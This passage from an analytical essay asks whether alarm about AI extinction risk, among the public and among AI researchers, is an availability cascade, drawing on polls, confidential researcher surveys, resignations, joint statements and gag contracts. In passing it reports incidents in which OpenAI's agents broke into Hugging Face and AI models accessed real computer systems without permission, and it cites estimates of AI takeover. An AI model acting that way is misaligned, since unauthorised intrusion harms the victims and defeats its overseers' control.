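The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has put large sums into AI companies, has done more than most people to popularise Kuran and Sunstein's idea. In his essay *Availability Cascades*, he calls their article the most important he has come across in 20 years. The essay never mentions AI, so readers who cite it against AI alarm are applying it to AI themselves. It also gives them little support, because Andreessen says that whether a subject has set off a cascade does not show how important it is.

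The argument about motives returned in September 2026. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan for controlling AI much more intelligent than people, which is an odd way to attract investors. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up money to speak. He still owns shares in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, and the slowdown he wants would presumably make them less valuable.

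### The reply that people are responding to events

Defenders of the alarm can point out that it followed real events. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real computer systems without permission. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and cited it in television interviews as a reason for his fears, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that existing models posed no risk of extinction. The break-in is therefore good evidence that laboratories can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone.

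Well-informed people share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. An alarm that began among specialists, who have information of their own, looks different from one that began among people who could not interpret a soil test. But specialists talk mostly to one another, and nobody has direct evidence about machines that do not exist.

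Whether people who know more about AI worry more about it depends on how knowledge is measured. At the end of 2024, 36 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Some of the latter may have meant that they had read a great deal about its dangers. People who use AI at least once a week are more optimistic about it than others, and in June 2025 about half of them expected it to have a positive effect on society. In a YouGov poll early in 2026, 43 percent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that any technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all respondents.

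In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) answer critics who say that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the concern. On this account, people were reacting separately to the same thing. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer, though whether the argument is sound does not depend on who makes it.

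### Did concern rise before or after the incidents?

The incidents of 2026, including the break-in, cannot explain the rise in YouGov's figures from 36 to 45 percent, because the rise was over by April. Other worries had also grown by then. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent by March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In May, 71 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). People may have been reacting to new products, to news about jobs or to each other.

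The best evidence on September comes from Reuters and Ipsos, which had asked the same question about AI's effect on society since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent called the effect negative in the poll that ended on 20 September. The figure was 36 percent in August, after the break-in but before Coxon's post. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

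The largest burst of online attention the subject had ever received changed this measure very little, even though 69 percent of people said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. Perhaps many of those who saw the post were already worried. The question was also about present harm to society, so a person could become afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

A second comparison suggests that people may take cues from their own political side. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had lived through the same incidents, so if each person had weighed the break-in for himself, we would expect conservatives to have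 become at least a little more worried.

This looks like a local cascade among liberals. But liberals and conservatives also read different news, and many conservatives may trust a president who favours fast development. The divide is narrower in Politico's poll, where 72 percent on the left and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 percent of each side thought destruction almost certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll taken the same week, says that views of AI do not closely follow party.

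The chain of reactions is easy to trace among prominent people. Coxon resigned, Hubinger backed him, and the warning became, in Axios's words, "vastly more explosive". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed and published proposals for slowing AI development. News outlets then commissioned polls about the fear and reported the results, so readers learned how many other people were afraid.

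These people are reacting to other people's reactions, as a cascade requires. But Amodei had expressed a similar opinion a year earlier, when he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The chain of reactions seems to have changed who spoke and how many people listened more than it changed what the speakers believed.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys, which asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction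 or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from about 50 to 57 percent.

| How much people had heard about the subject | Number of people | Raised their estimate (percent) | Lowered it (percent) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
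| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their estimates because of a speaker's confidence, or because they heard good arguments for the first time that the experts had already taken into account. If the second explanation were the only cause, newcomers should have ended up close to the experts. But all the groups had started with similar estimates, and afterwards people who had known less gave higher ones. This slightly favours the first explanation.

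The study is very limited evidence. Only two experts changed their answers, the experts rated their own expertise, and people who attend a talk with that title are unusual. Soares, who gave the talk and helped to write the study, runs an institute that campaigns on this danger. Nobody repeated the event with a sceptical speaker, who might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

The study also did not test for a cascade, because audience members heard what Soares thought and why, but did not learn what the rest of the audience thought until after they had answered, if at all. Its results do suggest that newcomers would be easiest to move if a cascade began, particularly since their confidence in their estimates rose more than anyone else's.

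### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was doing harm today. The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, replied that people could care about both.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who had read accounts of existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Polls are consistent with this. Worry about jobs grew along with fear of extinction in 2025 and 2026. The share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans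 Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In CBS's poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

However, people can report one more worry in a survey without giving up another, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. Talk of extinction could therefore still displace other subjects in a parliament even if it doesn't displace people's other worries. The experiments and polls don't test this.

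### Enthusiasm and reassurance

The theory applies to hope as well as fear. Andreessen says that start-up founders are also availability entrepreneurs, whose job is to set off a cascade around a product. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Investors may have copied one another, taking others' confidence as evidence, but they may also have tried ChatGPT separately and been impressed. If the alarm counts as a cascade because it grew quickly and some people profited from it, so does the investment.

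The public has shown little sign of such enthusiasm. In 2026 only 9 percent of Americans told Gallup that AI did more good than harm. If a cascade of optimism took place, it was probably among investors and executives.

Reassurance can spread in the same way if people are penalized for sounding worried. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the campaigners to an apocalyptic religion, and Weiss-Blatt lists having seen too much science fiction among the signs of a "doomer". Ridicule like this is what Kuran and Sunstein mean by a tax on an opinion. It could have kept worried people quiet in 2024, and Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers still soften their words in the press to "sound sensible".

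Among the general public, though, private concern also fell during the lull. People answer YouGov's questions on a website, without an interviewer, and fewer of them expressed concern there too. They likewise had little reason to feign alarm on a web form in the spring of 2026, so most of the 45 percent were probably sincere. Sincere alarm fits an informational cascade and separate reactions to the news equally well.

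### Data that would separate the explanations

The first YouGov polls on extinction came after GPT-4 and the pause letter, so they cannot show how much either raised concern. All of these polls also survey different people each time, so the change among liberals might come from people changing their minds or from people with different opinions starting to call themselves liberal.

Comparing similar places helped to identify a cascade in the music experiment, but that is hard to do here. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry also grew in Britain in September 2026, but Britons and Americans were reading the same posts by researchers. No country followed the break-in without also hearing the American reaction to it.

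Questioning the same people every month would help test the cascade explanation. Pollsters could ask whether they had heard about the break-in and about Coxon, and how worried they thought other people were. If those who knew only about the break-in became as frightened as those who had also followed the reaction to it, the cascade explanation would lose most of its support. A weekly count of news stories about extinction would show whether editors began to cover the fear before or after the public felt it.

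An experiment could test this more directly by giving one group a plain report of the Hugging Face attack and telling another group, which reads the same report, that most Americans were frightened. Any extra fear in the second group would be a response to other people's fear.

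## What AI researchers say in public and in private

Before 2023, few AI researchers said in public that AI might destroy humanity. Some may have been afraid and hidden it. Others may never have thought much about it, or may have concluded that the danger was remote. Only those who hid a fear engaged in knowledge falsification.

Confidential surveys help separate these explanations. If researchers were hiding fear, they should express much more of it in a confidential survey than at a conference. If they sincerely disagreed with the alarm, their confidential estimates should also be low. If they had never thought about the risk, they would make up an answer on the spot, and small changes to the question might change that answer a lot.

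### Four rounds of one survey

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the 2024 results in September 2026. Critics and journalists most often discuss the survey question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

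*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers kept the 2016 round of the survey confidential and left its subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views would not be more likely than others to reply. The answers are therefore close to what Kuran calls private opinion.

Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

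| Round | People invited | Response rate (percent) | People included | Median estimate (percent) | Average estimate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 17 | 738 | 5 | 15.7 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 15 | 2,778 | 5 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10 | 1,580 | 10 | 18.3 |

AI Impacts gave respondents different versions of the question, so its 2022 estimates rest on only 149 answers and its 2023 estimates on 1,321. The 2016 question covered only "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as an example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median answer of 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022. Another team used slightly different wording between those two surveys and got 2 percent.

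The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the answers changed less than that suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median moves from 5 to 10 once half of them say 10 or more. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent did, depending on the version they saw. In 2024, 51 percent did across all versions. The average, which does not jump this way, rose by about two points.

### Who answered, and what the question assumed

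Nine out of ten people did not reply to the 2024 survey invitation. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. If those who put the chance at 10 percent or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51 percent among respondents would still correspond to about 26 percent of everyone invited.

Self-selection probably distorted the results less than that. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about a tenth of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have replied out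 of fear.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Some researchers also suspected that AI Impacts' funders had influenced the framing. The funders include organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes extinction risk from AI very seriously.

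Grace replied that the public should know whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. This is reasonable, and she has published counterarguments to the claim that AI will kill everyone. But asking for a probability commits people to a number. Someone who thinks the whole question is speculative can still type "5", and a reader can't distinguish that answer from a considered estimate.

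How researchers ask for the number can also change the answer. When another team gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in" some number, people's estimates of extinction risk fell almost a million-fold. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would react like this, because those who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those who hadn't.

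### When researchers chose the worry themselves

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open-ended question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories.

Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of the answers, less than hype about AI (5.1 percent). The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as an ordinary technology. In the same survey, 87 percent thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

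The low figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control", meaning worries that AI systems will not do what people want, was a separate category with 4.0 percent. "Advanced AI" had 2.0 percent and "disempowerment" 1.0 percent. Across all the related categories, at most 10.4 percent of people named something in this area, about as many as named malicious use. This is an upper limit because an answer could have up to three labels, so some people may be counted more than once, and because some "advanced AI" answers were mild. One person wrote only that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was "the most interesting one".

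Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that academics and company researchers named existential risk about equally often. She did most of the sorting and says it involved subjective judgement. The comparison could easily have missed a difference, because only about 30 of the researchers outside universities and research institutes (3.4 percent) named existential risk.

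The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who opened the survey. They analysed answers from 4.3 percent of the 99,516 people they invited, and AI Impacts uses roughly this figure when comparing the survey with its own. Neither sample represents the whole field. O'Donovan's survey included people who merely apply AI in other sciences, whereas AI Impacts invited only people who had published in six leading conferences and journals.

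### How one person can give both answers

An AI researcher can put the chance of eventual catastrophe at 10 percent and still say, without hiding anything, that misinformation worries her most, because she sees it every day. Similarly, a man who lives near a geological fault and sees a 10 percent chance of a devastating earthquake in the next thirty years may well say he worries most about his mortgage, because it is due every month and he can do something about it.

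In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 percent of respondents thought that false information, such as fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Only 43 to 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals or AI that causes a catastrophe. Among 2023 respondents who thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

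The London question also let each person name only one worry out of dozens, which can spread answers widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025 that found such a spread. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or only 100 billion dollars in losses. When they picked their top three concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

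The availability heuristic probably plays a part too. People answering an open question name whatever comes to mind most easily, which in 2024 was more likely to be fake videos than human extinction. A question that mentions extinction makes people consider it when they might not have thought of it themselves. So the London survey may understate how seriously researchers would take the risk if they considered it, while the answers to AI Impacts' question may suggest that they think about it more than they do.

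A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. Someone who believed in that 10 percent and ranked dangers by expected harm would put extinction first. Researchers who rank it lower may be judging dangers by how close or certain they are, as the man near the fault does, or they may not really believe the number they gave. We cannot tell which from the surveys, but the answers change with the wording of the questions, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

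### Indifference and sincere disagreement

Much of researchers' silence about AI risk does not look like preference falsification, because people who have hardly heard the arguments for concern have no fear to hide. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Their lack of concern may also be a cause of their ignorance, since unworried people may see no reason to read about safety.

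Other researchers know the arguments and reject them. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better versions of itself. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. People who think that will naturally worry less about losing control of it. In the London survey, 5 percent of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those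 who did not.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 55 percent of AI researchers said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This is evidence that many researchers sincerely think the concerns are mistaken, but a worried researcher who knew that most colleagues held this view might well keep quiet.

### What Hinton and Bengio say about their earlier silence

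Geoffrey Hinton's account contains two reasons for his silence about AI risk, which apply to different periods. When he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer believed it. For most of his career, then, he kept quiet because he was not worried. He also said he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. This second reason accounts for a much shorter silence, which included the weeks when other researchers were signing the open letter calling for a pause.

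Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has said that he knew the arguments about AI risk for years before he took them to heart. He partly blames his wish to feel good about his own work. That wish influenced his opinion itself, so he wasn't hiding what he believed, and this was not preference falsification. Even a confidential survey in 2019 would have recorded him as calm. Like Hinton, he also says that AI advanced much faster than he had expected.

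Hinton and Bengio are more believable than the late joiners Kuran distrusts because they do not claim to have agreed all along. Still, it may be easier to admit having been wrong than to admit having been afraid for years and said nothing.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, makes the most direct claim of a gap between private and public statements. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes him on executives who soften their words for the press: "I hear the same people express fear privately". If he is right, these executives are engaging in knowledge falsification.

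This is one person's report about people he doesn't name, and he was campaigning for a slowdown when he made it. The heads of the leading companies had also acknowledged at least some of the danger publicly. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Amodei later gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. If what they say in public differs from what they say in private, the difference is that they discuss a large risk calmly in public and fearfully in private.

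Some AI researchers say their employers fired them after they raised concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, says the company dismissed him in 2024 partly because he sent its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for raising concerns. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the present harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. These cases suggest that employers dislike public criticism in general, which would discourage people from voicing worries about either extinction or present harms.

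### Silence by contract

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and policy there, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so embarrassed him. OpenAI then told former employees that it would release them from the promise not to criticise it.

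A researcher who stays silent because she fears her colleagues' scorn has less to fear as more of them speak, so her silence can end suddenly, as the threshold model describes. A former employee bound to silence by a contract, however, risks losing the same shares no matter how many colleagues speak. He stays silent until the company releases him or he decides he can afford the loss.

The OpenAI agreement covered criticism of the company, not opinions about AI. A former employee could presumably still have said that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, as long as he did not call OpenAI careless. So the contracts can explain why outsiders heard little about how the company handled risk, but not why researchers in general said little about extinction, since most of the people AI Impacts surveyed had never worked at OpenAI.

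The secrecy clause probably did the most to mislead people. Silence from someone who has signed such an agreement is no evidence of what he saw, but outsiders who don't know he signed will take it as a sign that he saw nothing alarming. The listener in the dump example makes the same error when she assumes that every calm neighbour is sincere.

### Statements that people sign together

A joint statement can make speaking out easier because nobody has to go first. The organisers collect names in private and publish them all at once, so people who would speak only if several hundred others did can speak on the first day.

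The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, used this method in May 2023. It published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preface, the center wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make widely known how many experts shared those concerns. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

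The organisers believed they were dealing with hidden opinion, and the AI Impacts surveys lend this some support. The 2022 round came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 round came five months after the statement. Between the two, extinction went from a fringe subject to one that company heads signed a statement about. The median confidential estimate was 5 percent both times, and the average rose by half a percentage point. Typical researchers had not become more afraid, so the main change was in how many people talked about the risk and who they were.

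This does not prove that the signers had been hiding their views. Nobody had asked most of them before, and they may have had reasons other than fear for not raising the subject. The surveys also cover the whole field, and the signers were a small and unusual part of it. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds within the previous few months.

Signing also reveals very little about what a person thinks, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign the sentence as sincerely as someone who puts it at 90 percent.

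In June 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released its former employees from agreements not to criticize the company, thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies not to enforce such agreements, to set up anonymous ways to report risks, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal.

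Six of the thirteen signatories did not give their names. Four of these still worked at OpenAI and could have lost their jobs. The other two had already left, and OpenAI had said by then that it would not hold former employees to their promises. They must have been cautious partly for other reasons, such as distrust of that assurance or fear of what future employers would think. The anonymous signatures are better evidence of pressure than most of the testimony, because people with a reason to hide their names did so in the same document that their colleagues signed openly.

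In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch. The rise from thirteen names to more than 1,100 in two years could mean that far more employees had become worried, that signing had become safer, or simply that the companies had many more employees. The signers were not reacting to Coxon, who resigned about two months later. AI systems had improved greatly since 2024, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so many employees may have changed their minds independently after seeing the same evidence.

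Some people who spoke up in September 2026 had clearly changed their estimates. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He had already been open about the risk, publishing an estimate in 2023 that gave a 22 percent probability of an AI takeover, but he now thought it might happen sooner.

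There is little sign that the wider field changed its mind that month. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. Almost 40 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, compared with the 34 percent in AI Impacts' 2024 survey who would have felt most optimistic about slower progress. The small sample and different wording could easily account for that gap. Nearly half of the 103 still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

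### Pressure to sound alarmed

Doubters can face the same pressure as worriers, depending on where they work. Suppose a researcher applies to an organisation that works to prevent AI from destroying humanity. She privately puts the chance of that at 0.1 percent. She has good reason to say 5 percent, because the staff would wonder why someone who thought the danger so small wanted the job. Her colleagues may then take her 5 percent as independent confirmation of their own fears.

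Funding could have a similar effect. Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk comes from a few donors who believe in that risk, so researchers who kept getting reassuring results might expect to lose funding. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because money for its survey has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents. Grace also told Scientific American that she doesn't know what all her colleagues think about extinction, and that their beliefs vary more than people assume. If she is right, people who doubt the risk can work at AI Impacts, though colleagues who don't know each other's views may be avoiding the subject.

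Coxon's description suggests that the pressure varies between employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. An Anthropic employee who thought the danger absurd might find it as awkward to say so at lunch as a frightened engineer would find it to admit fear at a company where everyone laughed at the idea. The employee might also feel obliged to sign a statement that the rest of the team had signed.

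Employers may also gain from talk of dangerously powerful AI, which critics call "fear marketing." The London survey provides weak evidence that some company researchers privately think such talk is exaggerated. Seven percent of company researchers named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of university researchers, and company researchers were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI risks. If company researchers say less about hype in public than in a survey, that would be preference falsification in the opposite direction from the one Coxon describes.

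However, companies also benefit when the public is calm, because frightened voters may demand regulation. So company researchers who play down the risks are no more impartial than those who play them up. Their survey answers are better evidence of what they believe than their public statements, but only because nobody could reward them for those answers.

Researchers in the field as a whole seem able to doubt catastrophe publicly with little penalty. Dietterich, van Erven and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, all criticised the 2023 survey under their own names. Mitchell objected that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. LeCun has mocked fears of extinction for years while holding some of the most prestigious jobs in AI. If researchers are penalised for such doubts anywhere, it is probably within the smaller world of safety organisations and some of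 the companies. That would be a local cascade, which would barely show up in national or worldwide surveys.

Other people's opinions may influence the results of even a careful expert study. The 272 experts in the study rated each risk anonymously, which reduces pressure to conform, but they also saw one another's reasoning and revised their ratings over three rounds. If they had good reasons to learn from each other, their final ratings are better than their first ones. But they could also have copied a mistaken majority, as some students did with the coloured balls.

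### What nobody has measured

No survey has yet compared what the same AI researchers say in public and in confidence. The AI Impacts surveys record confidential estimates and the joint statements record public positions, but nobody can match the two person by person. A researcher's calm public statement could therefore reflect fear, indifference or a sincere belief that the risk is small.

Researchers' public and private estimates would be fairly easy to compare. AI Impacts could tell a random half of its respondents that it would publish their estimates next to their names and promise the rest confidentiality. With 1,580 people, this would detect differences of about five percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10 percent or more. A list experiment with the same people would be much less precise, with a margin of about ten points, but nobody would have to give their name. Either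 method could reveal both hidden doubt and hidden fear if the results were reported separately for safety organisations, companies and universities.

Nobody has published an estimate of how badly AI researchers misjudge one another's views on AI risk. AI Impacts asked researchers whether people's concerns arose from misunderstandings, but did not ask them to guess how many of their colleagues would give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If most researchers guessed far too low, the field would be in a state of pluralistic ignorance, and publishing the true figure might lead more of them to speak up about the risk. AI Impacts has published the figures since 2017, and it would be useful to know whether researchers who have seen them talk about the risk more openly.

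According to Portfolio, Grace's team thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where it finds names. These researchers' opinions matter most because they have seen the newest systems, but they are also the hardest to reach and have the most to lose by speaking. An employer could survey its own staff, but employees who did not trust the company with their public criticism might not trust it with a confidential questionnaire.

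## Proposed remedies and the objection that they sideline the public

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to make the American government less responsive to sudden public alarm. They cite an estimate that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money, or as many as it already does for $31 billion less. Rules on car steering columns cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost more than $10 million. Cascades may explain part of the difference, because they can lead people to demand action on a small danger while ignoring a larger one. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein refer readers to a critic who doubts such figures.

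### Where the reforms would interrupt a cascade

The American system already has some brakes, such as a second chamber of Congress and the president's veto. Kuran and Sunstein proposed six more.

| Reform | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Damages for knowing falsehoods about products | Campaigners starting a scare with a claim they know is false |
| A public risk information site | People relying on their neighbours for want of better information, and doubters thinking they are alone |
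| Peer review of the evidence behind regulations | A weak study becoming official support for the alarm |
| A risk oversight committee in Congress | Legislators paying to reduce one danger without comparing it with others |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Expensive rules that do little good or cause other harm |
| Better-insulated civil servants | Officials giving in to sudden demands |

The information site is the most interesting of these because it addresses both copying and fear of disapproval. It would give the estimated probability of each risk in terms a high-school student could follow, with more technical detail for those who wanted it. It would set out both sides where scientists disagreed. Kuran and Sunstein preferred a private organisation to run it, because people would be slower to trust a government site.

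The site would also publish an anonymous and a non-anonymous survey on each controversy. If many more people doubted a danger in the anonymous survey, other doubters would learn that others privately agreed with them. The Saudi experiment on women's work later gave this idea some support, since men who learned what their neighbours privately thought behaved differently. There is less reason to expect facts alone to calm people, because balanced articles did not clearly make the messages less negative in Jagiello and Hills's experiment.

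In peer review, outside scientists check an agency's evidence. Kuran and Sunstein think it might have contained the Love Canal and Alar scares early on. But somebody leaked the Love Canal chromosome study before the reviewers had finished with it, so reviews have to be quick enough to finish before the evidence leaks. Reviewers can also be afraid to question a popular alarm, so Kuran and Sunstein suggest keeping their names secret. They add that scientists have their own biases.

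The congressional committee would rank risks and have power over laws and spending. Its hearings would let Congress return to a subject after the excitement had passed. In the executive branch, Kuran and Sunstein wanted to strengthen the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews other agencies' rules. During a scare, its experts would investigate doubtful claims and publicise any errors. OIRA would also be responsible for making sure serious risks received attention.

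### What governments had already tried

OIRA had existed since 1981. Under Presidents Reagan and Bush it made agencies reconsider rules it thought inefficient, but President Clinton gave this work less emphasis. Sunstein ran the office from 2009 to 2012.

The clearest success that Kuran and Sunstein report came in 1992, when cost-benefit analysis helped to defeat a proposal to make young children fly in their own safety seats. Analysts found that the extra cost would lead some families to drive instead, so the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. Cost-benefit analysis can also support regulation, and it helped to bring about limits on lead in petrol and on the chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

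Courts had already done some of this. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA ban on asbestos in brake parts, partly because the agency had not considered evidence that the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented.

By 1999 twelve states had laws that let food producers claim damages from people who spread falsehoods about perishable products. Texas beef producers sued the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey and lost, apparently because they could not show that she had said anything she knew to be false. Kuran and Sunstein thought such laws were at least as likely to do good as harm, but they worried that the threat of a lawsuit would stop people from reporting real hazards.

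These laws would miss most of the cascades that Kuran and Sunstein describe, because many availability entrepreneurs believe what they say. Nobody has shown, for example, that the NRDC disbelieved its own estimate of the danger from Alar. In principle the laws cover a scientist who calls a chemical on apples deadly while privately thinking it is safe, but proving what he thought would require a record of what he said in private.

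None of these examples shows a reform stopping a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein do not claim that a public scare lay behind the child-seat proposal, and without a scare the proposal would have been easier to defeat. A harder test would be whether officials would publish an unwelcome analysis during a scare like the one that led parents to throw away apples.

### Whose values should decide?

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) again blamed faulty reasoning for much public fear and proposed giving more power over risk to experts who use cost-benefit analysis. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that he had overlooked *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of a good society.

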